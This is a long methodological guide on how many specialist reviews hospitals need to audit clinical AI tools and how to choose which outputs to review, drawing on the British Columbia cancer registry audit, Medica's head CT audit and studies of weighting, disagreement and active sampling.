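If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random outputs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is almost exactly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 reviews with no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs contain an error takes about 3,000 error-free reviews,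 or 500 hours at ten minutes per note.

Standard software can hide this uncertainty. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how language models gather clinical evidence, human reviewers checked 100 cases and found the top-ranked item of evidence relevant to the diagnosis in every one. The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%, calculated by repeatedly resampling the same 100 cases. Because all 100 were successes, every new sample was perfect too. By the rule of three, the failure rate in such cases could be as high as about 3%.

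*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of whether AI models produce harmful output. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would complete a 313-prompt test with no failures 73% of the time. A run of 520 harmless answers shows only that the rate is below 0.57%.

An audit can also fail a system that meets the limit. Suppose the hospital will accept a serious error in up to 1% of notes and plans 300 reviews, hoping to find none. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 300 clean reviews is only 22%. One error raises the upper confidence limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 1 error in 300 is compatible with a true rate of 1.6%. Two errors raise it to about 6.3/n. A hospital that expects an occasional error should therefore plan about 475 reviews to allow for one, or about 630 to allow for two.

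The fewer errors a system makes, the more reviews it takes to measure its error rate. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a model for Kentucky's cancer registry that missed 0.3% of the reports it should have caught and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. Reviewers auditing 1,000 reports of each kind would find about 97 false alarms, which puts the true rate between roughly 8% and 12%. They would find only about 3 misses, so the true miss rate could be from 0.1% to 0.9%, a ninefold range.

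### Is the AI as good as the specialists?

The British Columbia Cancer Registry asked this question about a model that was going to take over work from its staff. The registry receives pathology reports from across the province and must record the tumours that meet national and international reporting rules. Since 2020, it has used eMaRC, a rule-based program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to pick out the reports that may describe such a tumour. eMaRC flags about 127,000 reports a year, and the registry's experts were reading all of them. About 38,000 were false alarms. The registry trained a language model to separate the true cases from the false alarms.

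Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) describe the audit in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*. They drew a random sample of the reports that eMaRC had flagged, and the model and the experts classified each one separately. The experts' screen hid any earlier classification, so the software's answer could not influence theirs. The design copies a single-blind clinical trial but is more convenient in one respect, because an expert and a model can read the same report without affecting each other, whereas a patient who has received one drug is no longer a fair test of another.

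The registry set up the audit as an equivalence trial, which starts from the assumption that the model and the experts differ by at least a stated amount. The auditors reject that assumption only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to accept. The formula for the number of reports is

N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / δ)² × p(1 − p)

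The margin is δ, and p is the experts' expected accuracy. The value of z₁ depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, here the chance that the audit shows equivalence if the two are equally accurate. The registry chose a power of 97.5%, for which z₂ is also 1.96. It set p at 98%, based on its own earlier estimates, and δ at 2 percentage points. Dividing the sum of the z values, 3.92, by 0.02 gives 196, and squaring gives 38,416. Multiplying by 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 gives 1,506 reports.

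The registry allowed one minute per report, so the reading takes about 25 hours. Gondara and colleagues later divided the sample into twelve monthly portions to make the work manageable.

### The registry's results

On test data, the model had correctly classified 98% of the reportable tumours and 90% of the false alarms, which met the registry's operational benchmark. In the audit, it correctly classified only 85% of the reportable tumours and 70% of the false alarms. About 89,000 of the reports that eMaRC flags each year describe reportable tumours. The model would miss about 1,800 of these a year at the 2% miss rate from the test data, and more than 13,000 at the 15% rate from the audit.

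Gondara and colleagues found two main causes. The first was that the team had tried to include every kind of non-reportable tumour when selecting the 40,000 training reports, so kinds that are rare in practice were far too common in the data. The test reports came from the same 40,000, which probably explains why testing did not reveal the problem. The second cause was an overcomplicated design. One program extracted features from each report, and another used those features to classify the report, applying cut-offs the team had tuned on its own validation data. The cut-offs did not work in real use, and the complexity made the fault harder to trace.

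The team then selected another 40,000 reports at random, of which 65% were reportable. It replaced the old design with two simpler language models that receive slightly different parts of each report. A report counts as reportable if either model classifies it as reportable. On 30,400 test reports from 2021 to 2023, this version correctly classified 98% of reportable tumours and 92% of the others. Gondara and colleagues report that a second audit matched these figures, with the confidence interval for the difference inside the 2-point margin, and that the models went into routine use.

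The first audit could have shown that the model was much worse than the experts with fewer than 1,506 reports. If the experts had read only 100 reportable cases and the model had classified 85 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 77% to 91%, far below the experts' 98%. The second audit needed the full sample, because showing that two readers are nearly equally accurate takes many more cases than showing that one is much worse.

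Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* that a test set is only a proxy for real use. They recommend a small expert audit before launch and regular audits afterwards, such as every six months.

### How the assumptions change the number

The figure of 1,506 depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

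| Plan | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| The registry's: 2-point margin, 97.5% power, experts 98% accurate | 1,506 |
| 1-point margin | 6,024 |
| 3-point margin | 670 |
| 80% power | 769 |
| Experts 95% accurate | 3,650 |

The margin affects the sample size most, so an auditor short of time will be tempted to widen it. *How to Calculate Sample Size in Randomized Controlled Trial?* (2009), from which the registry took its formula, says clinicians and statisticians should agree on the margin and not change it afterwards, because too wide a margin lets ineffective treatments pass as equivalent. The registry's staff can judge whether a margin is tolerable more easily if it is converted from a percentage into cases. Two percentage points of 127,000 reports is 2,540 additional errors a year.

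Lowering the power to 80% saves almost half the reading, but an AI that is exactly as good as the specialists would then fail one audit in five. The hospital might rebuild or withdraw a sound tool as a result. Whether 80% is enough depends on how serious that mistake would be and whether the hospital could run a second audit.

The registry's formula also uses too small a z₂. An equivalence trial has to rule out both that the AI is much worse and that it is much better, so it can fail in two ways. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, use a larger z₂ for this reason. By their method, 1,506 reports give about 95% power, and the registry would have needed about 1,730 for 97.5%. For 80% power, the number is about 1,030 instead of 769.

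Most hospitals want to know that the AI is not much worse, and don't need to rule out that it is better. Being not much worse is called non-inferiority, and the registry's formula is correct for testing it. Flight and Julious give the example of nurse practitioners taking over work from doctors. If the nurses did better, an equivalence trial could fail, while the same result would be a success in a non-inferiority trial. Gondara and colleagues describe their aim as checking that the model is "not significantly worse", so non-inferiority would have suited them better.

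All these numbers assume that the AI and the specialists are equally accurate. If the AI is slightly worse but still acceptable, showing that it is acceptable takes more cases. In Flight and Julious's tables for equivalence trials with 90% power, a true difference of a quarter of the margin raises the sample size by 44%. For the registry, a difference of that size would mean that the AI is 97.5% accurate and the experts are 98% accurate.

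Errors that the AI and the specialists share, by contrast, reduce the sample needed. If each is wrong on 2% of reports, independently of the other, then exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.92%, of reports. This is the 2p(1 − p) in the formula. Only these reports, about 59 of the 1,506, help to show which reader is better, since both get the same score on the rest. In practice, experts and the AI often make errors on the same reports. If a quarter of each reader's errors were shared, they would disagree on 3% of reports, and the sample would fall to 1,153.

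The rate of disagreement is hard to guess in advance, but auditors can measure it early. In *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022) propose starting with the smallest sample that could be enough, counting how often the two tests disagree, and then recalculating the sample size. Nobody looks at which test was right until the end, so the early count does not bias the result.

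Several specialists can also share a large sample. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) aimed to show that a program judges MRI image quality much as human readers do, to within 10 points. Its four readers had limited time, so the study planned to divide at least 640 cases among them, with no case read twice.

### When the specialists are also the reference standard

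The equivalence formula assumes that specialists make mistakes, with an accuracy of 98% in the registry's case. But Gondara and colleagues also describe the experts' judgment as the gold standard, which would make their accuracy 100% by definition. A model with an accuracy of 98% would then lie exactly on the edge of the 2-point margin, and no sample would be large enough to show that it was inside.

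This makes the second audit difficult to interpret. Even if the experts' accuracy is 98%, the rebuilt model's 92% on non-reportable tumours is 6 points lower. Averaged over the registry's mix of reports, the model's accuracy is about 96%, still 2 points below the experts'. The published figures support equivalence for reportable tumours but not for non-reportable ones, where errors are false alarms. Gondara and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements or the confidence interval, so readers can't check which comparison the verdict is based on. The distinction may not matter much to the registry, because a false alarm takes some staff time while a missed report can leave a cancer out of the records.

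A hospital can avoid the circularity by scoring both the AI and the specialists against something else, such as a biopsy or the agreed verdict of a panel. *Utilizing a domain-specific large language model for LI-RADS v2018 categorization* takes the second approach for a language model that sorts liver findings in MRI reports by their likelihood of being cancer. The model matched the consensus on 73 of 117 findings, or 62%. Two radiologists, each classifying the same findings alone, scored 86% and 90%. The model was clearly worse than both, but without their scores a reader might have judged it against a standard of 100%, which neither radiologist reached.

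Where no independent standard exists, auditors can ask whether the AI disagrees with specialists more than specialists disagree with each other. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* uses this idea to compare two kinds of hip X-ray in children. Four doctors measured the same angle on both kinds, and the study tested whether switching between them added more than 3° to the variation already found in repeated measurements on the same kind.

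*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for language models. At least three people judge each item. A program repeatedly draws three human judgments per item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and compares agreement within the mixed panel to agreement within the all-human panel. The AI passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. Across 201 model-dataset pairs, not all of them medical, models passed 35% of the time, or 47% when each used its best prompt.

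About 100 items are often enough for this test. With three specialists per item and five minutes per review, reviewing them takes the 25 hours budgeted in the previous section. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes an earlier test of the same kind, explains that two reviewers are too few because the result then depends on which of them the AI resembles, and there is no consensus to compare it with. If a department has only one expert, the paper recommends recruiting less qualified reviewers and testing whether their judgments or the AI's are closer to the expert's.

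Like comparisons with radiologists' reports, agreement tests miss any errors that the AI and the specialists share. They can justify using the AI for a task in place of one more specialist, but finding shared errors requires later evidence, such as a repeat scan or a biopsy.

Auditors should also avoid treating "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence, since a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two readers. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* tests a tool that looks for rectal cancer growing into nearby veins. It compares the AI's agreement with senior radiologists to the agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists, and reports no statistically significant difference (p = 0.074). That result doesn't establish that the two levels of agreement are the same. The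 breast pathology study handles this better, because its researchers had set no equivalence margin and so did not treat intervals that included zero as evidence of equivalence.

### Rare conditions and subgroups

The calculations so far count all outputs together, but sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition. The number of random outputs to review is therefore the number of true cases needed divided by the prevalence. If 3.7% of patients have the condition, finding 100 true cases takes about 2,700 random outputs on average. Reviewing them would take 45 hours at one minute each, or 225 hours at five minutes each. To be 95% sure of getting at least 100 cases, a department would need to review roughly 3,200 outputs. Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%.

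Measuring specificity takes far fewer cases than measuring sensitivity. With a prevalence of 10% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for respiratory infections, needed 1,383 people to measure a sensitivity of 90% but only 82 to measure a specificity of 95%. The researchers planned to add archived and artificial specimens for the rarest infections, because the 10% was an average and some infections would have produced too few positive results.

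An AI can have high overall accuracy but poor sensitivity, as in the pneumothorax example. In an accuracy audit of 457 patients, only about 17 would have a condition with a prevalence of 3.7%, and the AI could miss half of them and still be 95% accurate overall.

Subgroups also multiply the work. Measuring accuracy to within 2 points in each of four age groups takes four samples of 457, or 1,828 reviews. If one group makes up only 5% of patients, a random sample would have to include more than 9,000 outputs to contain 457 from that group. Comparing two groups takes even more reviews per group, because both results are uncertain. Measuring the difference in accuracy between men and women to within 2 points would take about 913 reviews for each group.

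The rule of three also applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug side effects. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 notes, 30 of which are about children, the error rate could be up to 1% overall but nearly 10% for children.

An audit needs even more outputs when the condition is rare and the subgroup is small. Finding 100 true cases at 3.7% prevalence in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take about 27,000 random outputs, more than any audit budget in this field is likely to cover. A department in that position has to find cases by a method other than random sampling, pool its results with other hospitals, or accept that it can't measure sensitivity for that group.

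### From a fixed budget to the smallest problem it can reveal

The number of reviews is often fixed before anyone calculates a sample size. Auditors can then use the formulas in reverse to find out what the available reviews can detect. Whittle and colleagues describe this for confidence intervals, where the researcher enters the sample size and calculates the width rather than choosing a width and calculating the sample size.

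The hypothetical hospital in the previous section had capacity for 12 reviews a year for each low-risk tool, 84 for each medium-risk tool and 264 for each high-risk tool. The table shows what an audit of each size can achieve, with 1,500 reviews for comparison. The last column gives the error rate a tool would have to reach for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming its normal rate is 5%.

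| Reviews | Margin of error if accuracy is 95% | Upper limit on the error rate if reviewers find no errors | Error rate that the audit would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Too few to estimate | 22% | 32% |
| 84 | ±4.7 points | 3.5% | 13% |
| 264 | ±2.6 points | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| 1,500 | ±1.1 points | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The figures in the last column are calculated in two steps. The first step is to set the number of errors at which reviewers would conclude that the tool has become worse. With 84 reviews and an error rate of 5%, they would expect about 4 errors, and the probability of 9 or more is less than 2.5%, so 9 is a reasonable threshold. The second step is to find the true error rate at which 80% of audits would reach that threshold, which is about 13%.

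With 84 reviews, the hospital would thus probably miss a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. With 264, it would probably detect that rise but miss one from 5% to 8%. Twelve reviews are enough only to detect a tool that has started to fail on about a third of its outputs.

Detecting a small change takes many records, even when errors are common. SESAME also cites a study of harm to children in 16 hospitals, where reviewers expected 25 adverse events per 100 admissions and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in that rate. They planned to read 240 records from each hospital, or 3,840 in all, covering six years of admissions.

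If the smallest problem an audit can detect is larger than the hospital can tolerate, the hospital needs more specialist hours, a narrower question or results from other hospitals that use the same tool. If it can get none of these, it should at least state the limit. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that reports on clinical AI give the size and frequency of audits, how common failures are, and which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. For one of the medium-risk tools above, the hospital could write, "We review 84 notes a year, which is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to about 13%, but probably not a smaller one."

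## Choosing which outputs the specialists see

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that specialists review a random sample of outputs. Specialists spend most of their time on such a sample confirming correct outputs, so auditors often want to select outputs another way. Each selection method limits what the audit can measure.

| Outputs reviewed | What the reviews can estimate | What they can't estimate |
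|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Error rate, sensitivity and specificity | Results for small sites or rare conditions, unless the sample is very large |
| Random sample within each site, patient group or AI result | The same after weighting, plus a result for each group | Results for groups that nobody defined in advance |
| Only outputs the AI flagged | The share of flags that are correct | Missed cases, and so sensitivity |
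| Cases where the AI and the clinician disagree | Which of the two is right more often when they differ | Errors they share |
| Cases that users report | What kinds of failure occur | How common the failures are |
| Outputs the model is unsure of | The error rate among those outputs | Confident errors |

### The list behind the sample

Auditors draw a sample from a list of outputs called the sampling frame. The results don't apply to outputs that weren't on the list.

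Gondara and colleagues drew the British Columbia registry's audit sample only from reports that the older eMaRC program had marked as reportable, because the language model sorted only those. If eMaRC wrongly clears a cancer report, that report never reaches the model or the experts. The 98% sensitivity in the second audit therefore applies only to tumours that eMaRC had passed on. If eMaRC also missed 2% of reportable tumours, the two programs together would catch about 96%.

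The registry could check this by having experts read 300 randomly chosen reports that eMaRC had cleared, which would take five hours at one minute each. Even if they found no reportable tumours, up to 1% of all cleared reports could still describe one. If eMaRC clears several hundred thousand reports a year, 1% would be thousands of reports.

An audit that selects cases from the AI's outputs will miss patients for whom the AI produced none. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example of a tool that moves abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list but is not approved for children. A child's scan showing a brain haemorrhage waits several hours for a report, partly because the radiographer who noticed the haemorrhage assumed that the tool would flag it. Comparing the tool's outputs with the hospital's list of scans would show which scans the tool had not processed,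 and it takes no specialist time.

### Random and stratified samples

Medica, a British company that reports scans remotely for hospitals, uses software from Qure.ai to flag possible bleeding inside the skull. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how an internal tool drew 1,416 head CT scans at random from 27,432, which came from 44 hospitals over four months. Removing 101 duplicates left 1,315 scans. Thirty radiologists reviewed them, with one radiologist per scan.

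The radiologists found bleeding in 112 scans, and the AI had flagged 96 of these, or 86% (95% confidence interval 78% to 92%). Of the AI's 165 flags, 58% were correct. These figures need no adjustment because the draw was random. Users can also watch for patterns in the errors. Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were on the surface of the brain, and auditors described eight of those as small or tiny. The most common cause of false alarms was movement during the scan.

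The auditors picked their own cases from a shared worklist, depending on which hospitals' systems they could log in to. This did not bias the overall figures, as long as somebody reviewed every sampled scan. But if the company had stopped the audit halfway, the completed reviews would have under-represented hospitals whose systems few auditors could log in to. Letting auditors pick their own cases this way also makes hospitals hard to compare, because different auditors may have read each hospital's scans. A company can avoid both problems by giving all its auditors access to every system and assigning the scans at random.

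Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors could see the AI's result, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Four of the seven authors work for Qure.ai.

Even 1,315 scans were too few to check the smaller hospitals. Nineteen of the 44 together supplied about a tenth of the sample, an average of seven scans each, so a typical small hospital had at most one bleed. Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the outputs into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Auditors then combine the results according to the size of each group:

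overall error rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of all outputs × error rate in that group's sample)

How to divide the reviews among groups of outputs depends on whether the audit is meant to estimate overall accuracy or compare the groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues simulated thousands of audits of a language model that had answered multiple-choice questions with known answers, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews split equally among the groups, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. When they split the reviews in proportion to group size, it was off by 2.5 points. An equal split uses too many reviews on small groups that hardly affect overall accuracy, although it is usually better for comparing the groups.

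Proportional sampling has the opposite weakness, because it selects few items of rare types. For *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked an automatic scorer's grading of language models' answers to cancer care questions. Reviewing all 2,005 items would have taken each oncologist about 67 hours, so they reviewed a stratified sample of 225. One part of the sample covered six question types in proportion to their numbers. It included 77 items of the most common type but only 3 of the rarest, too few to judge the scorer on that type. The researchers also recorded the seed, the starting number for the random selection, so anyone with the data can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced awkward cases.

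### Reviewing only what the AI flagged

The simple audit in the Royal College of Radiologists' pneumothorax (collapsed lung) protocol covers only films that the AI flagged. Auditors use it to calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. They also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the collapsed lung before the report arrived, since a flag is most useful when nobody has noticed the problem.

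In the invented example from the first section, the positive predictive value is 54% (45 of 83 flags), and the five missed pneumothoraces are among the films that nobody reviews. A hospital that tracked only positive predictive value could mistake a decline for an improvement. If the vendor raised the threshold so that the AI flagged 40 films, 36 of them correctly, the positive predictive value would rise to 90%, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 72%.

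Hospitals usually have definitive results for a few unflagged patients, because doctors ordered further tests for other reasons. Adding these patients to the flagged ones doesn't give a fair sample. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the resulting verification bias, in which sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test.

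### Weighting by the chance of selection

Auditors can correct for unequal selection if they know each output's chance of being in the sample. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and flags 500 of them. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 10 flagged outputs, so the auditors review 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones instead.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 500 | 9,500 |
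| Outputs reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 5 | 1 in 95 |
| Weight of each review | 5 | 95 |
| True cases found | 60 | 1 |
| Estimated true cases among all outputs | 300 | 95 |

The reviewers found 61 true cases, and the AI had flagged 60 of them. Inverse-probability weighting counts each review as one divided by its chance of selection. Each unflagged output had a 1 in 95 chance, so the one missed case counts as about 95. The 60 flagged cases count as 300, so the weighted sensitivity is 300 out of 395, or 76%. Without weighting, it would be 98%.

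Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. For one miss in 100 reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the 9,500 unflagged outputs could contain from about 2 to about 517 misses. Even if the 300 flagged cases were known exactly, sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. If the specialists found no misses in the 100 reviews, there could still be up to 285 among the unflagged outputs, by the rule of three.

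Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much one patient can change estimated sensitivity. In their hypothetical screening programme, 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, compared with 40 of 400 patients with normal scans. The biopsies find 50 cancers in the first group and 5 in the second. Sensitivity is 91% without weighting and 57% with it. The weighted figure would be 77% if the biopsies in the second group had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one.

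Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer reported a weighted sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, which found no disease in anyone with a negative swab. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case would have reduced the sensitivity to 70%.

Reviewing extra flagged outputs does little to reduce this uncertainty. In Medica's audit, the AI missed 16 bleeds among 1,150 unflagged scans. To find another 16, radiologists would have to read about 1,150 more unflagged scans, regardless of how they chose which flagged scans to read. Auditors can save time only if they have some indication of which unflagged outputs are likely to be wrong.

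### Reviewing disagreements

The original radiology report can provide that indication. In the fuller version of the pneumothorax protocol from the first section, an expert reviews only the films on which the AI and the report differ, and auditors count the AI as correct on the rest. Software finds the differences by searching the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax".

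Suppose the reports on the 1,000 films contain no false alarms but miss 4 of the 50 pneumothoraces, including 2 that the AI also missed. The AI and the reports then disagree on 43 films: 38 false alarms by the AI, 3 pneumothoraces that appear only in the reports and 2 that only the AI flagged. An expert could read these films in under an hour, and the 5 pneumothoraces among them would bring the total to 48 when added to the 43 that both flagged. The AI flagged 45 of the 48, which gives a sensitivity of 94%. Its true sensitivity is 90%, because the two shared misses are among the 914 films that both cleared. If the expert also read 100 of those films at random, they would have about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two.

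The protocol recommends starting in shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results. Auditors can then calculate what the College calls the enhanced detection rate, the share of confirmed pneumothoraces that the AI flagged and the report missed. Here it is 2 of 48, or 4%. Once the tool is live, radiologists may see its result before they write the report, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence because of automation bias.

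The FDA calls checking only disagreements "discrepant resolution" and warns against it in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic test studies. The agency knows of no valid way to calculate sensitivity or specificity from the disagreements alone, even if the check is perfect. The method can show which of the two is right more often, but not by how much. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that researchers typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

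The Royal College of Radiologists recommends manual review for measuring accuracy but accepts a simple comparison for detecting change over time, if auditors use the same method each time. Using the simple comparison this way is reasonable as long as the radiologists' own miss rate stays about the same.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) gives the formulas and an invented example. In the example, a laboratory runs 3,000 specimens through a new test and an imperfect older one. It then applies a perfect test to 200 specimens from each of four groups: both tests positive, both negative, only the new one positive and only the older one positive. After weighting, the new test's sensitivity is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Counting every agreement as correct would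 have given 98.6%. The design uses 800 perfect tests, while a simple random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

Two-thirds of the specimens in that example have the condition. For a rare condition such as pneumothorax, auditors should choose most of the films for extra review from those that both the AI and the report cleared, because these contain the shared misses. The check also has to be more accurate than the two original readings. A second radiologist looking at the same film may overlook the same faint line, whereas a CT scan would usually show whether a pneumothorax is present. Searching patient records for a chest drain or a CT diagnosis in the following days could find some shared misses without anyone rereading a film.

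### When a vendor filters the cases

Disagreements can also reveal what radiologists have missed. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial service for this purpose at a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Software from Oxipit compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and flagged 5,289 (21%) in which it detected an important finding missing from the report.

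A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed all of these in under five hours, averaging about three seconds per film, and forwarded 47 to the hospitals' own radiologists, who saw only those. They confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules or masses and 6 pneumothoraces, and rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding was not clearly there.

This is an efficient way to find mistakes, since three-quarters of the films that reached the hospitals' radiologists contained one, but it doesn't give a reliable count. The vendor's radiologist dismissed 5,242 films without access to earlier scans, and nobody at the hospitals checked those decisions. If the hospitals had read a random 100 of the dismissed films and found no relevant misses, up to 3% of the dismissed films, or about 157, could still have contained one.

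The study's rate of relevant misses, 0.1% of all films, is far below the 2.4% and 11.3% in two earlier studies of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. Topff and colleagues think their rate is lower because they included all reports and used a stricter definition of relevance. The vendor's filter could be another reason. The study can't show how often the AI missed something, because the software raised a flag only when it detected a finding that the report lacked.

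Some of the excess flags came from the wording of reports. In a random tenth of the flagged cases, 18% of the reports used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a particular finding. A department that plans to search its own reports should expect the same problem and test the search on a few dozen reports before relying on it.

### User reports and searches for weak spots

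Staff who use a tool every day see far more of its outputs than auditors do. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that surveys and other user feedback can give early warning of problems that formal audits miss. Specialists should review the cases users report, but auditors should leave them out of the error rate. If a random sample of 200 contains 8 errors and auditors add 10 errors that users reported, the rate appears to rise from 4% to almost 9%.

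Auditors can also deliberately search for weak spots. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a program chooses each case for review from the area where it predicts the worst results. The audit tests whether accuracy falls below a chosen threshold in any group that makes up at least 5% of cases.

The statistical test works like a series of bets against the AI. The auditor's stake grows when the selected cases contain more errors than the threshold allows and shrinks when they contain fewer. Once the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, the auditor can conclude that a weak group exists, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. This limit holds no matter when the auditor decides to stop.

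Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The program learned to concentrate on the weak categories, although they were not identified in advance. In some of the experiments, about 20 reviews were enough to show that a weak group existed.

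A search like this cannot estimate average accuracy, because the program deliberately picks difficult cases. A pass is also less reassuring when the search is less thorough. In the simulations, systems with a real fault often passed the less effective searches.

### Cases the model is unsure of

Many models attach a confidence score to each output. Reviewing the outputs with the lowest scores usually finds more errors per hour, but it misses errors with high scores, which clinicians may be less likely to question. The scores can also be badly wrong. When Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions with images, all eight were overconfident on average, and in the worst case the average confidence was 60 percentage points higher than the accuracy.

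Active sampling uses the scores more carefully. Outputs with low confidence get a higher chance of review, the others keep a lower one, and weighting corrects for the difference. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use a formula that also draws on the model's predictions for outputs that nobody reviews. For an error rate, it is

estimated error rate = average over all outputs of [f + r × (y − f) / π]

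where f is the predicted probability that the output is wrong, r is 1 if a specialist reviewed it and 0 if not, y is 1 if the specialist found an error and 0 if not, and π is the chance of review. Unreviewed outputs contribute only their prediction, and the reviewed ones correct the predictions for everything they represent.

The method works best when the chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. Overconfident scores make the estimate less reliable. Suppose an overconfident model leaves an output with only a 1% chance of review. If a specialist reviews it and finds an error, it counts as about 100 errors, but if nobody reviews it, it counts as almost none. The estimate then depends heavily on whether that output is reviewed. In some tests on survey data, Li and colleagues found active sampling less precise than a simple random sample of the same size.

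They solve this by mixing in random sampling. If the budget covers 10% of outputs and auditors choose half of the sample at random, the chance of review for that output rises from 1% to 5.5%, and its weight falls from 100 to about 18. The method adjusts the mix to the quality of the scores, moving towards purely random sampling when they are poor. Across the tests, it was essentially never worse than random or ordinary active sampling.

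Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, also give every item a minimum chance of review. Their program starts with random reviews, uses them to estimate where human judgments are hardest to predict, and lets auditors stop as soon as the result is precise enough. On a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human judgments to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That reduction of a fifth is useful, but few hospitals can obtain 870 reviews of one tool, and smaller samples provide less data for choosing which items to review.

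Choosing some outputs at random is also the only protection against failures that the confidence score doesn't reflect. For example, a new scanner could change the images so that the AI makes more mistakes while its confidence stays high. If confident outputs can't be selected, the specialists never see those mistakes, and weighting the reviewed outputs can't account for them.

For most hospitals, sampling from a few fixed groups is more practical than updating each output's chance of selection after every review. Suppose a department has time for 264 reviews of a tool that produces 10,000 outputs, and treats an unflagged output as doubtful if the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist's report disagreed with the AI.

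| Group | Outputs | Reviews | Weight of each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Unflagged but doubtful | 320 | 64 | 5 |
| All other unflagged outputs | 9,180 | 150 | 61 |

Only the 150 reviews in the last row can find cases that the AI confidently missed and the radiologist missed too. They will also be the least interesting to do, and the department may be tempted to move them to the doubtful group. If the 150 reviews find no such misses, the department can say that these misses probably affect no more than 2% of the group the reviews were drawn from, or about 180 patients.

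## Spreading the reviews over the year

The sample of 1,506 reports takes 25 hours to read. The British Columbia registry could not release its few experts for all of that time at once because it needed them for other work. Gondara and colleagues therefore divided the sample into twelve equal monthly portions of about 126 reports, each of which takes about two hours to read.

Reviewing a portion of the sample each month also reveals faults sooner. A fault that began just after an annual audit could go unnoticed for a year. The older eMaRC program passes about 10,600 reports a month to the language model, so if the model's error rate rose from 2% to 15%, each month of delay would add about 1,400 errors. The twelve portions still add up to the full sample, so the registry can run its equivalence test at the end of the year.

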